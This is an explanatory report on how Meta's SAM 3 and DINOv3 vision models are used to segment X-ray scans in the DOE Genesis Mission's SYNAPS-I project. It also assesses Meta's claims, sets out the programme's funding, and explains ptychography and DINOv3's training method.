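# Meta's AI models in the first wave of Genesis Mission projects

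## The Genesis Mission and what Meta reported in July 2026

The Genesis Mission is the United States government's programme for using artificial intelligence in scientific research. It is led by the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories. On 21 July 2026, Meta published a post titled *How Meta's AI Models Are Powering the First Wave of Genesis Mission Projects*. Meta (2026) named only one project, SYNAPS-I, and two models, SAM 3 and DINOv3. Five national laboratories are collaborating on SYNAPS-I, using the models to label X-ray scans. They aim to get the labelled scans to scientists while the experiment is still running.

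Both are vision models, which take in images rather than conversation. SAM 3 (Segment Anything Model 3) outlines objects in images and video. DINOv3 learns visual patterns from unlabelled images. Meta trained both on natural images (ordinary pictures of the visible world), so their usefulness here depends heavily on how well that training carries over to images such as the inside of a plant stem.

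### The programme

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Secretary of Energy carries out the programme within the Department of Energy (DOE), and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Much of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system that DOE must build and run. The platform is to bring together supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. DOE is to use it to train new scientific models and to have AI agents test hypotheses and run parts of experiments.

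DOE had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, and 270 days (until 21 August 2026) to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department also has to draw up standard agreements for outside partners, covering how data and models are shared and who owns anything the work produces.

The aim usually quoted for the Genesis Mission comes from a Department of Energy press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and does not appear in the order issued the same day. In the release, the department promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" and named Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, as the programme's leader. Gil repeated the aim at an Amazon Web Services event in June 2026, applying it to all of America's trillion-dollar-a-year research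 and development, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). It was still the headline aim a year after the launch, when Zhang (2026) interviewed Gil for the American Institute of Physics in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

DOE did not define productivity in the release or give a baseline, so it would be hard to tell in 2035 whether the country had doubled it. The closest thing to a measure is the executive order's requirement that the Secretary report every year on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototype technologies.

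SYNAPS-I belongs to the first batch of projects, the "seed projects" that the Department of Energy (DOE) began in late 2025, before it held any open competition for funding. In *ModCon AIExpo* (2026), DOE counted 16 early model teams, including SYNAPS-I and teams for nuclear power, fusion, the power grid and critical minerals, so Meta's post covers a small part of the programme. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) leads SYNAPS-I, with Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC as partners. The name now stands for SYnergistic Neutron And Photon Science – Intelligence, but an early Berkeley Lab description gave the ending as "Autonomous Science – Imaging".

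### Why the laboratories have more images than they can read

A light source here is a machine that makes extremely bright X-rays for experiments. Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source (ALS) is about the size of a football field. Electrons circle its ring at nearly the speed of light and give off X-rays as magnets bend their path. The X-rays leave the ring along beamlines, each of which ends in an instrument station where researchers place a sample in the beam. Visiting teams get a fixed amount of beam time and then go home with their data.

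One common use is micro-CT, which works on the same principle as a hospital CT scanner. The sample turns in the beam, a detector records it from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional volume with detail down to about a micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. The volume consists of grey values that reflect how each part of the sample affects the X-rays. It has no labels to show which parts are water vessels and which are the wood around them.

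Segmentation adds that information by marking which pixels belong to which structure. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "vessel" or "bark". Instance segmentation separates individual objects, so that two vessels lying side by side count as two. Researchers need segmentation before they can measure anything, such as how many vessels have dried out since the last scan.

Segmenting images by hand is slow. Berkeley Lab noted in *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) that a battery material may contain millions of grains and particles, which are traditionally identified one at a time. Scanning, meanwhile, has become quick. According to *Leveraging Modified Ex Situ Tomography Data for Segmentation* (2025), a synchrotron (a ring-shaped light source like the ALS) can complete a full CT scan in seconds to minutes, while a conventional laboratory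 X-ray source needs hours. One scan contains hundreds to thousands of slices, and a study that follows a process over time may contain tens or hundreds of scans, which is too many images to label by hand.

Facility upgrades have made the mismatch worse. Argonne National Laboratory has made its X-ray beams up to 500 times brighter, according to its article *Argonne’s upgraded X-ray source being linked with nation’s top supercomputers*. With one high-resolution technique, scanning a square millimetre produces 200 terabytes of data, according to the laboratory's *AI enables realtime coherent imaging*. The detectors deliver data faster than conventional software can turn them into images, so scientists cannot see their results during the experiment or use them to adjust it.

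The delay matters because beam time is scarce. If noise or a badly chosen setting ruins a scan, a team that learns of it weeks later cannot go back and repeat it. *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* (2026), a paper on fast segmentation of synchrotron scans, argues that a rough labelled image during the session is enough for users to decide whether to carry on, repeat the scan or change its parameters. This matters for judging Meta's claims, because a quick segmentation can be useful at the beamline even if it needs correcting before publication.

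Alex Hexemer, the Berkeley Lab scientist who heads SYNAPS-I, said in February 2026 that segmentation models existed for images of everyday objects, but "they don't work well for scientific data". The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The model keeps most of what it learned from its original, larger training set while adjusting to the new kind of image. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* recommends a less resource-intensive variant, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on a modest number of annotated images.

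A laboratory that wants to do either on its own computers needs the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model has open weights when its developer offers those numbers for download, though the licence may restrict their use. Meta offers DINOv3 this way. It also released the weights and code for SAM 3 in November 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

### Meta's claims

Meta begins its post by reporting that DOE's light and neutron sources now produce tens of petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That must be only a fraction of what the newest instruments can produce. Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation* (2026) reports that SLAC expects its X-ray laser to generate up to 40 terabytes a second. At that rate, one machine would produce ten petabytes in about four minutes. Meta's figure presumably describes what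 the facilities currently record.

Meta also says detectors have gone from one image every six seconds to 100,000 images a second, which would be a 600,000-fold increase. It gave no instrument or date for either figure, and the higher one is well above the 2,000 frames a second that Argonne's system handled in its demonstrations at the Advanced Photon Source. The ratio also overstates the growth in segmentation work, because in some techniques a computer combines many detector frames into one picture, and only that picture needs labelling. Nobody disputes that detectors have become faster, but the ratio does not measure the backlog.

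According to Meta, SAM 3 traces the precise boundaries of structures in a sample, and DINOv3 identifies what each structure is and where it sits. The SYNAPS-I team fine-tuned both models on images from DOE beamlines, then ran them on 300 Nvidia A100 processors at national supercomputing centres such as NERSC at Berkeley Lab. Meta says the scientist at the instrument gets back a reconstructed and labelled 3D volume in about 15 minutes.

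Meta works through one example, a study of drought in grapevines. The team took micro-CT scans of vine stems at the ALS. The software identified the xylem vessels, the microscopic tubes that carry water up the plant, and coloured the water-filled ones differently from the dry ones. Repeated scans show how the vessels change as the drought goes on. According to Meta, each time step used to take a month of expert annotation and now takes 15 minutes.

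This comparison, the most striking in the post, sets a month of human labour on annotation alone against 15 minutes of elapsed time for the whole job, including reconstruction, on several hundred processors. The speed-up is between about 600-fold and 3,000-fold, depending on whether "a month" means working hours or calendar days. The 15 minutes also excludes whatever labelling people did beforehand to produce examples for the fine-tuning. A laboratory makes up that time only if it goes on to scan many similar samples. Whether the laboratories' own technical accounts support the figures of 15 minutes and 300 processors is a separate question.

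The starting point for such comparisons also varies. Elsewhere in the same post, Meta wrote of "weeks" of expert effort per dataset and of a "months-long" bottleneck. A SLAC scientist spoke of going from months to minutes. ASNT, a society for nondestructive testing specialists, published an article in which the same project cuts analysis from years to days. Each description may be true of some dataset, because samples differ so much in size and difficulty. But they are illustrations, and it would be a mistake to average them or treat any one as the project's measured gain.

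Meta said the team had 60 researchers across the five laboratories. It argued for open models on the grounds that national laboratories keep unpublished data and their own AI models on government infrastructure and do not send them to outside cloud services. They therefore cannot use a model for this work if a company offers it only through its own servers. Because Meta lets people download SAM 3 and DINOv3, the team could fine-tune and run them inside its own secure systems. Meta calls this "open source", though some would not accept that use of the term because the models come with their own licence terms.

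Meta is right that a laboratory needs a model it can run on site if its data cannot leave. This may not rule out every supplier of closed models, because a company could install a model on government machines under contract. Meta did not discuss that possibility.

Meta also expects AI at these facilities to help scientists form hypotheses, to recommend the next experiment, and to apply what is learned at one beamline to the others. It gave no results for these uses.

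### Darío Gil's remarks

In the post, Meta quoted Gil, who was director of research at IBM before he joined DOE. He described SYNAPS-I as a system that analyses data as they arrive, guides the experiment in real time, and replaces slow manual steps with automated decisions. He said this "compresses discovery time from days to moments" and called the resulting way of doing science essential to the full potential of the Genesis Mission.

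Meta said only that the remarks were made "at the recent Trillion Parameter Consortium", a global initiative for people working on AI and high-performance computing. Gil most likely made them at the group's conference in Baltimore, held from 31 May to 3 June 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne at TPC26* lists him as the opening plenary speaker, with a talk called *Reshaping Discovery: AI, the Genesis Mission, and a New Era for Science*. Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*, a trade-site profile, confirms that he spoke at the June meeting but mentions only his comments on international cooperation. No transcript of the plenary seems to be public, so this report relies on Meta's quotation for the wording.

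In the quoted passage, Gil praises the project as a whole and does not mention Meta, SAM 3 or DINOv3. He also describes software guiding the experiment, which goes further than the grapevine example, where the software gives a labelled volume to a scientist who decides what to do next. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026), published in November, describes an automated run in which the project's software examined images as they came in, picked out the interesting regions of a sample and scanned those again at high resolution, with no human intervention. Gil's description therefore fits at least one of the project's demonstrations, though not the one Meta chose to present.

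### A company's account of its users

Meta's post is promotional. It appeared on the company's AI site under the heading "Open Source", as part of a series on organisations that use Meta's models, including the University of Pittsburgh. Meta cites such users in its product announcements too. When it launched DINOv3, it noted that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was using the previous version, DINOv2, in robots for exploring Mars. The July post was also conveniently timed. One day later, at the first Genesis Mission Summit, the Department of Energy announced the first projects from its open competition and more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

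Meta's claims may still be true. A company is well placed to know who uses its models, and the laboratories' publications confirm the project's outline, membership and purpose. But Meta had a strong incentive to pick a success and describe it generously. Berkeley Lab had less reason to emphasise Meta's role, and its February account of SYNAPS-I mentioned neither the company nor the two models.

The largest gap in the post is accuracy. Meta gave no figure for how often the labels are right, for either the fine-tuned or the original models, and did not mention whether an expert checks the results. Speed means little without this information, because a volume that arrives in 15 minutes with a tenth of the vessels mislabelled might be fine for deciding whether to repeat a scan but useless for a paper on drought.

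Meta also did not report how many labelled images the team used for fine-tuning, who labelled them, or whether the team retrained the whole of each model or only a small part. Another laboratory would need these details to roughly estimate the cost of doing the same for bone or battery electrodes.

The post contains nothing about a contract, a payment or any other formal agreement between Meta and DOE, and it does not make clear whether Meta's engineers helped with the work. Because the weights are open, the laboratories could in principle have accepted the licence and downloaded both models like any other user, without ever contacting the company.

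Meta did not explain why the team chose these two models. U-Nets, a network design that began in medical imaging, were one alternative, and researchers have trained them for years to segment scans of this kind. The one reason Meta offered, that a laboratory can download its models and adapt them in-house, applies equally to any other model with open weights.

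## Which Genesis projects use Meta's models

SYNAPS-I is the only Genesis Mission project on record as using Meta's models. The title of Meta's post suggests there are others, since it uses the phrase "First Wave" and the plural "Projects". People have also used "first wave" for two different sets of projects, which adds to the confusion.

### What "first wave" means

Meta did not define "first wave", but it almost certainly meant the seed projects, because it wrote of Genesis growing "from seed projects to full programs" and the one project it described began in late 2025. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, instead used "first wave" for the 278 projects that DOE selected through open competition and announced on 22 July 2026, the day after Meta's post.

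DOE added to the confusion by calling those 278 the "first Genesis Mission projects", although the seed teams had been at work for months. The slides it presented in March, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (Department of Energy, 2026), listed ten efforts, including SYNAPS-I, under the heading "Work Has Already Started". SYNAPS-I is not among the 278, but anyone who read Meta's post that week could easily have concluded that Meta's models were part of the new awards.

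Earlier, on 10 December 2025, DOE announced more than $320 million in initial investments. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) divides them into four parts: the American Science Cloud, which hosts and distributes data and AI models; the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), whose teams build the models; 14 projects in robotics and laboratory automation; and 37 awards for preparing data and developing models. AIP reported that ModCon received $30 million and the American Science Cloud $40 million.

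SYNAPS-I is part of ModCon, and neither the Department of Energy (DOE) nor the laboratories seem to have published a budget for SYNAPS-I. DOE's notice of the ModCon award has a single entry, for Argonne National Laboratory under Rick Stevens, with no breakdown by team. DOE's separate list of $87 million in seed awards has entries for some early teams, including MAIQMag (quantum magnets) and OPAL (automated biology), but not for SYNAPS-I.

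So the project's money most likely comes from ModCon's $30 million. Berkeley Lab describes two similar teams, for particle accelerators and cosmology, as part of the same award. An equal split among the 16 early model teams would give each a little under $2 million, but there is no reason to think DOE split it equally. ModCon also has teams for shared work such as data preparation, model evaluation and security.

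### The 278 competitive awards and the October additions

DOE offered $293 million in Phase I and Phase II awards through its open call. A Phase I award pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show, with measurements, that AI improves one research workflow. A Phase II award is worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply directly for either, and those that do well in Phase I can compete for Phase II later.

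The Department of Energy (DOE) received about 5,000 submissions, its chief of staff, Carl Coe, said, according to MeriTalk. If that counts full applications, roughly one in 18 succeeded in July. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies still make up 157 of the 342 institutions involved. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. Selection only opened negotiations, and DOE kept the right to withdraw before issuing any money.

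On 8 October the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million together, and six Phase I awards. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The published numbers add up to 296 (278 plus 12 plus 6), and DOE did not explain the difference. It may have added a project to the July batch without announcing it, or miscounted.

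The funding is harder to reconcile. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) describes all seven of that laboratory's awards as Phase I. If every July project except the nuclear one received a Phase I award, the July and October awards would total between $360 million and $430 million, well above the $293 million on offer. DOE may have found more money, or the $293 million may cover only the first year of the longer awards.

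Some seed teams have since also won competitive awards. The October list includes MOAT-Core, which continues the seed project on particle accelerators, and AXESS, a project to design microchips for extreme conditions. In June, Stanford University had described AXESS as one of SLAC's Genesis collaborations. Meta presumably had this kind of growth in mind when it wrote of "full programs".

### How SYNAPS-I is organised

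Under Alexander Hexemer, SYNAPS-I draws on experimental facilities at all five laboratories and on supercomputing centres at three of them.

| Laboratory | X-ray or neutron facilities | Supercomputing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | Advanced Light Source | National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) |
| Argonne | Advanced Photon Source | Argonne Leadership Computing Facility |
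| Brookhaven | National Synchrotron Light Source II | |
| Oak Ridge | Spallation Neutron Source | Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility |
| SLAC | Linac Coherent Light Source, Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource | |

The Oak Ridge facility makes beams of neutrons, while the others in the table make X-rays. Neutrons can reveal some light elements, such as hydrogen and lithium, that X-rays barely detect. Berkeley Lab says seven user facilities are participating but names only the six in the table. The seventh may be Argonne's Center for Nanoscale Materials, because the project has run tests on a beamline that the center shares with the Advanced Photon Source.

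In a question-and-answer piece by Cindy Lee for the ALS, the team reported that it had developed neural networks at all six facilities. These include networks for ptychography, a way of computing images from scattered X-rays, so the statement does not mean that Meta's models run at all six. The grapevine study that Meta described took place at the ALS.

Besides speeding up labelling, the laboratories plan to train their own foundation model (a large, general model that others can adapt to particular tasks) on data from more than 100 beamlines. ASNT's *Real-Time AI Transforming Large-Scale Imaging at National Labs* gives its intended size as at least a billion parameters. The model would handle several kinds of data, including images and text. Argonne's Mathew Cherukara described the eventual system as a "cognitive partner" that generates hypotheses and helps turn the facilities into self-driving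 laboratories.

DOE's March slides label SYNAPS-I "Light and Neutron Imaging FM", where FM stands for foundation model, so DOE seems to see the laboratories' own model as the main product. The laboratories haven't said whether Meta's SAM 3 and DINOv3 will be parts of that model, starting points for its training, or tools the team uses until it has something better.

SLAC's more immediate goal is a "one-click" system, which its synchrotron staff are building to collect data and produce 3D images of materials such as battery cathodes. SLAC scientist Johanna Nelson Weker, quoted in Stanford's article, wants users to leave the beamline with results that are ready to publish. Those results would need much more accurate labels than a rough segmentation used to decide whether to repeat a scan.

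Berkeley Lab calls SYNAPS-I a public-private partnership that includes companies in AI, materials, pharmaceuticals and energy, but does not name them. When it introduced its three seed projects together, it listed six industrial partners for the accelerator project, including Nvidia and AMD, but only national laboratories for SYNAPS-I. These accounts give no sign that Meta is a formal partner.

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) confirmed in a short news item that the team fine-tunes SAM 3 and DINOv3 in-house. The item is probably a summary of Meta's post, since it closely repeats Meta's figures and its case for open models. It is still good evidence that the team uses the models, because a facility is unlikely to promote a false account of its own work, but it adds no independent evidence about how well the models perform.

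### Ptychography, the part without Meta's models

Berkeley Lab describes two lines of work in SYNAPS-I, segmentation and ptychography. The team uses SAM 3 and DINOv3 for segmentation, which labels the structures in an existing image. Ptychography produces the image itself, and much of the published work on it comes from Argonne. The grapevine scans did not involve ptychography, because micro-CT uses a different calculation to turn its measurements into a volume.

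The detail in an ordinary microscope's image is limited by the quality of its lens, and X-ray lenses are hard to make well. In ptychography, a computer forms the image instead of a lens. The instrument moves a sample through a narrow, coherent X-ray beam (one whose waves keep in step), stopping at many positions so that each illuminated spot overlaps its neighbours. At each position, a detector records a diffraction pattern, the bright and dark areas that the X-rays produce after scattering off the sample.

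The difficulty is that a detector measures only how bright the X-rays are. It loses their phase, meaning where each wave is in its cycle, and a computer needs both to work backwards to the sample. In the usual notation, *O*(*r*) stands for the sample, *P*(*r*) for the beam and *r*ⱼ for the beam's *j*th position. The detector then records

*I*ⱼ(*q*) = |ℱ[*P*(*r* − *r*ⱼ) · *O*(*r*)]|²

where ℱ is the Fourier transform, which describes how the wave spreads out on its way to a distant detector, and *q* is a position in the diffraction pattern. Squaring the magnitude is the step that discards the phase.

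The overlap makes the problem solvable because each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, and a correct image has to agree with all of them. A conventional program starts with a guess at the sample and calculates the pattern it would produce at each position. The program then replaces the calculated brightness with the measured one, keeps the calculated phase, transforms the result back and corrects its guess. It repeats this, often hundreds of times, until the calculated and measured patterns agree. The resulting images can be extremely sharp. More than a decade ago, researchers at the ALS used the method to image 5-nanometre structures in lithium iron phosphate, a battery material. But the repetition takes a lot of computing.

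Argonne trains a neural network to turn diffraction patterns into an image much more directly. This work began before SYNAPS-I. Argonne's earlier 2,000-frames-a-second system also used less radiation, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI Enables Real-Time Coherent Imaging*. For SYNAPS-I, the Argonne team built the physics of the imaging process into the network. Emon Dey, a member of the team, says this made the model more accurate and efficient on large volumes of data.

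The team tried the full workflow on microelectronics and quantum samples at Argonne's 26-ID beamline. ASNT reports ten times higher resolution and contrast than in similar experiments without AI, and results 100 times faster. The software processed 1.3 terabytes of data on a single graphics processor (GPU) in real time, whereas a comparable experiment without AI would take about 2,500 GPU hours.

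The speed figures are consistent with each other. A hundredth of 2,500 GPU hours is 25 hours, so a single GPU could have kept up with a scan that lasted about a day. The tenfold gain in resolution is harder to interpret because ASNT does not specify the baseline. The baseline can hardly be the best conventional ptychography, since ASNT notes that scientists had already reached this resolution, only more slowly. It may be ordinary scanning at the same beamline, where the width of the beam limits the detail. ASNT also does not say how the team measured contrast. The team sent the saved data to Argonne's supercomputing centre for further refinement, so the instant image was not necessarily the final one.

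Berkeley Lab has also worked on ptychography. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction*, Zheng, Kamdin and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to speed up the conventional repeated calculation. Hexemer and scientists from Argonne and SLAC are among the co-authors. This approach matches Berkeley Lab's description of the SYNAPS-I plan, which is to augment existing algorithms.

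It is unclear how much of this work Genesis funded. *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks* (August 2026), which drew on the Argonne, Berkeley and SLAC light sources, lists funding from other DOE awards, two of them for a "Collaborative Machine Learning Platform for Scientific Discovery". The laboratories were building such networks under several programmes at once.

Unsurprisingly, no Meta model appears in these accounts. SAM 3 and DINOv3 take images as input, and a diffraction pattern is not an image of the sample in any ordinary sense. A model that is good at outlining objects also offers no obvious help in recovering a lost phase. Meta claimed only the segmentation work. SYNAPS-I's ptychography results are therefore not evidence that Meta's models are useful, even though both may appear under the same project name.

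### Looking for other projects

The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes the title, lead investigator and institution of each competitive award. Meta, SAM, DINO and Llama (Meta's family of language models) do not appear in any title in DOE's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026), which covers the July selections. They are also absent from DOE's October descriptions of the Phase II projects on fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth separation, enzymes, microchips and accelerators.

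The laboratories' own pages are more detailed but don't identify any use of Meta's models either. Berkeley Lab describes each of the 13 competitive projects it leads, with their partners, and does not mention Meta or its models. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* describes more than a dozen seed projects without naming a Meta model. The only well-known company model it mentions is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, as a comparison for a project on tiny flaws in materials.

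This is weaker evidence than it may sound. Titles sometimes include a model's name, as in two of the July awards that name FM4NPP, a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics, but they usually describe the scientific problem instead. For example, a team at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas is building an assistant based on a large language model to prepare simulations of severe reactor accidents, and the title doesn't indicate which one.

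A few projects are natural candidates for Meta's vision models. One of Berkeley Lab's 13 projects will use computer vision to digitise old geological maps, to help find safe sites for nuclear waste. A University of Michigan team will reconstruct and interpret X-ray images of materials under stress in real time, which is close to what SYNAPS-I does. Either team could be using SAM 3 or DINOv3, but could also be using another open model.

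The partner lists also do not show how many projects use Meta's models. Berkeley Lab lists 39 further projects in which it is a partner (another version of its page listed 32), and Brookhaven contributes to 30 beyond the seven it leads. Because the projects share so much staff and software, methods from SYNAPS-I could spread quickly to others. So far, the public record supports counting only one project that uses Meta's models.

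### An older Meta model at Argonne

National laboratories also use Meta's models outside Genesis. The clearest case is tomo-center, a program that Tang, Liu and colleagues developed at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source (*Tomo-center*, 2026). It uses the older DINOv2 for a small but essential step in making a CT scan.

Reconstructing a volume requires the exact position of the sample's rotation axis on the detector. If the position is off by even a few pixels, edges appear double and streaks run through the volume. Existing programs can usually find the axis automatically, but they work less well on faint or very symmetrical samples. For those, an operator reconstructs one slice many times, guessing a different position each time, and picks the version that looks right.

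Tang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 to choose among the candidate slices, starting from Meta's released weights and training on about 110,000 reconstructed slices from 546 past experiments, including scans of bone, wood and soil. For each candidate slice, the program cuts out several square windows and uses DINOv2 to turn each one into a list of numbers that describes its visual features. A small added network gives more weight to the informative windows, combines them and estimates the probability that the axis is right. The program then chooses the candidate with the highest probability.

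The main test used 302 scans of a calcium carbonate sample, a material absent from the training data. The program's answer was within one pixel of the reference on 301 of them. It took about 24 seconds per scan, while Vo's method, a conventional one, took about one second. The reference answers were Vo's results after operators had checked them, so this test could show only that the program was about as accurate as Vo's method.

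DINOv2's advantage appeared when the images were noisy. Tang and colleagues simulated a hundredth of the original X-ray exposure on ten of the scans. The median error was half a pixel with DINOv2 and more than eight pixels with Vo's method. Ten scans of one experiment is a small sample, but the result suggests DINOv2 could be useful in practice, since researchers often cut the exposure to protect a delicate specimen or capture a fast change.

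Staff at the Advanced Photon Source now use the program every day, and it has helped process more than 2,000 scans from one series of experiments with little human intervention. Tang and colleagues' paper is in some ways better evidence for Meta's models than the July post, because it gives error rates, compares the program with established methods and describes its limits. It thanks Meta's DINOv2 team for the pretrained model. The funding came from Argonne's internal research fund, DOE's advanced computing programme and a biological and environmental research programme called eBERlight, and the paper does not mention the Genesis Mission.

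## How SAM 3 and DINOv3 work

DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, the model that Argonne uses to find the rotation axis of a scan. DINOv3 converts an image into vectors (lists of numbers) that describe each small region, and other software has to turn them into labels. SAM 3 takes an image and either a short phrase or an example, then outlines every object that matches. Meta trained the two models separately and in quite different ways, so it can make sense to use both on the same scan.

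### How DINOv3 learns without labels

Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025 with a technical report of the same name (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025). A peer-reviewed version, also titled *DINOv3*, followed in April 2026 (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2026).

The model is a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that treats an image as a sequence of small square patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 patches. The first layer converts the pixels of each patch into a vector. In every later layer, a calculation called attention updates each patch's vector using information from the other patches. A plain brown patch can therefore have quite different vectors in a picture of a dog and a picture of a table. The network also has one extra vector, the class token, which summarises the whole image.

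Most earlier vision models learned from human labels or captions. DINOv3 uses self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. Training uses two copies of the network, the student and the teacher. The software cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each image. The teacher processes the large crops, and the student processes all ten. A small added network turns each class token into probabilities over about 256,000 unnamed categories that form during training. The student's parameters then change so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's for a different crop of the same image. A close-up of a wheel and a view of the whole car should end up in similar categories, which can happen only if the vectors capture something the two crops have in common.

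In a separate training task for patches, the software hides some of them from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's output for the hidden patches using the ones around them.

Training adjusts only the student directly. After each step, the teacher's parameters *θ*ₜ move slightly towards the student's parameters *θ*ₛ:

*θ*ₜ ← *m* *θ*ₜ + (1 − *m*) *θ*ₛ

where *m* is a constant just below 1. The teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student, so its outputs are steadier than the student's.

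The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, which would be useless. To rule this out, the training procedure spreads the teacher's outputs evenly over the categories and pushes the vectors of different images apart. The complete loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

ℒ = ℒ_DINO + ℒ_iBOT + 0.1 · ℒ_KoLeo

Here ℒ_DINO measures how much the student's and teacher's outputs differ on whole crops, ℒ_iBOT measures how much they differ on hidden patches, and ℒ_KoLeo measures how tightly the vectors cluster.

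### Why long training damaged the patches

Segmentation depends on the patch vectors, and in the largest DINOv3 model these got worse as training went on. The model's accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising for a million training steps, but its segmentation accuracy started to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level.

Siméoni and colleagues traced the decline by picking one patch and mapping its similarity to all the others. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At 200,000 steps, a patch on an object resembled other patches on that object and little else. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled many unrelated patches. The patch vectors had also grown more similar to the class token. The whole-image task seems to have gradually outweighed the patch task, so that each patch's vector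 described the whole picture more than its own part of it. The model can still recognise a dog from such vectors, but the dog's outline is harder to draw.

Stopping early would have kept the good patches and lost the gains in recognition. The team instead added another term to the loss and called the method Gram anchoring. It uses a saved copy of the teacher from early in training, the Gram teacher, as a reference for how similar the patches should be to one another:

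ℒ_Gram = ‖ **X**ₛ **X**ₛᵀ − **X**_G **X**_Gᵀ ‖²_F

If the image has *P* patches and each vector contains *d* numbers, **X**ₛ is a table with *P* rows and *d* columns. Each row is the student's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1. **X**_G is the same table for the Gram teacher. The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Multiplying a table by its swapped version gives a *P* × *P* table called a Gram matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the cosine similarity between patches *i* and *j*. The double bars with the subscript F and the square mean the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

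If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the early copy and have drifted to 0.7 in the student, the squared difference is 0.25. Each pair appears twice in the table, so this one adds 0.5 to the loss. The table for an image of 256 patches has 65,536 entries. The loss depends only on the similarities between patches, so the vectors can still change. For example, applying the same rotation to every vector in the student would leave the loss unchanged. The student can therefore keep what it has learned since the early copy was made while recovering the earlier pattern of which patches are similar.

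Meta used the method to repair patch features that had already degraded. Because the Gram teacher adds computation to each step, the team switched on the new term only after a million steps. About 10,000 further steps were enough to restore the features. Siméoni and colleagues also found that turning the term on at around 200,000 steps prevented the decline.

The team improved the results further by giving the Gram teacher each image at twice the normal resolution and then shrinking its output to match the student's, which smooths out noise. On ADE20k, a test of everyday scenes with 150 classes, the segmentation score rose from 0.503 without Gram anchoring to 0.536 with the basic version and 0.557 with the high-resolution one. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of whole-image recognition, fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%.

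These segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and mIoU is the average over all classes. A perfect score is 1, which appears as 100 in the published tables because they multiply scores by 100.

### Training data, size and the smaller versions

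The full DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as the largest DINOv2, and each of its vectors contains 4,096 numbers. To build the training set, Meta started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Software grouped them by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, leaving 1.7 billion images that covered both rare and common subjects. The team added 28.5 million images similar to those in existing research datasets, along with some of those datasets.

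In shorter trial runs, a model trained on the selected images correctly identified 87.0% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist 2021, a species recognition test, compared with 70.1% for a model trained on a random 1.7 billion images.

The main training run took 61,440 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about ten days on 256 processors. Meta estimated that the whole project, including experiments, took nine million processor-hours, almost 150 times as much. Laboratories can download the finished model without repeating any of this work.

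Few laboratories would want to run the 6.7-billion-parameter model on every slice of every scan, so Meta made smaller versions by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The procedure is much the same as in the original training, except that the teacher is the finished large model, which no longer changes. The smaller networks did not have the patch problem, so they needed no Gram anchoring for this step. Meta trained several at once and shared the large model's outputs among them, since producing those outputs takes the most computation.

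| Version | Parameters | Computation for one 512 × 512 image (billions of operations) | ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 63 | 0.470 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 0.518 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 721 | 0.549 |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 14,515 | 0.559 |

ViT-L needs about a twentieth of the large model's computation, and its segmentation score is only 0.01 lower. Meta also distilled the large model into two intermediate sizes and into ConvNeXts, an older style of network that suits small devices.

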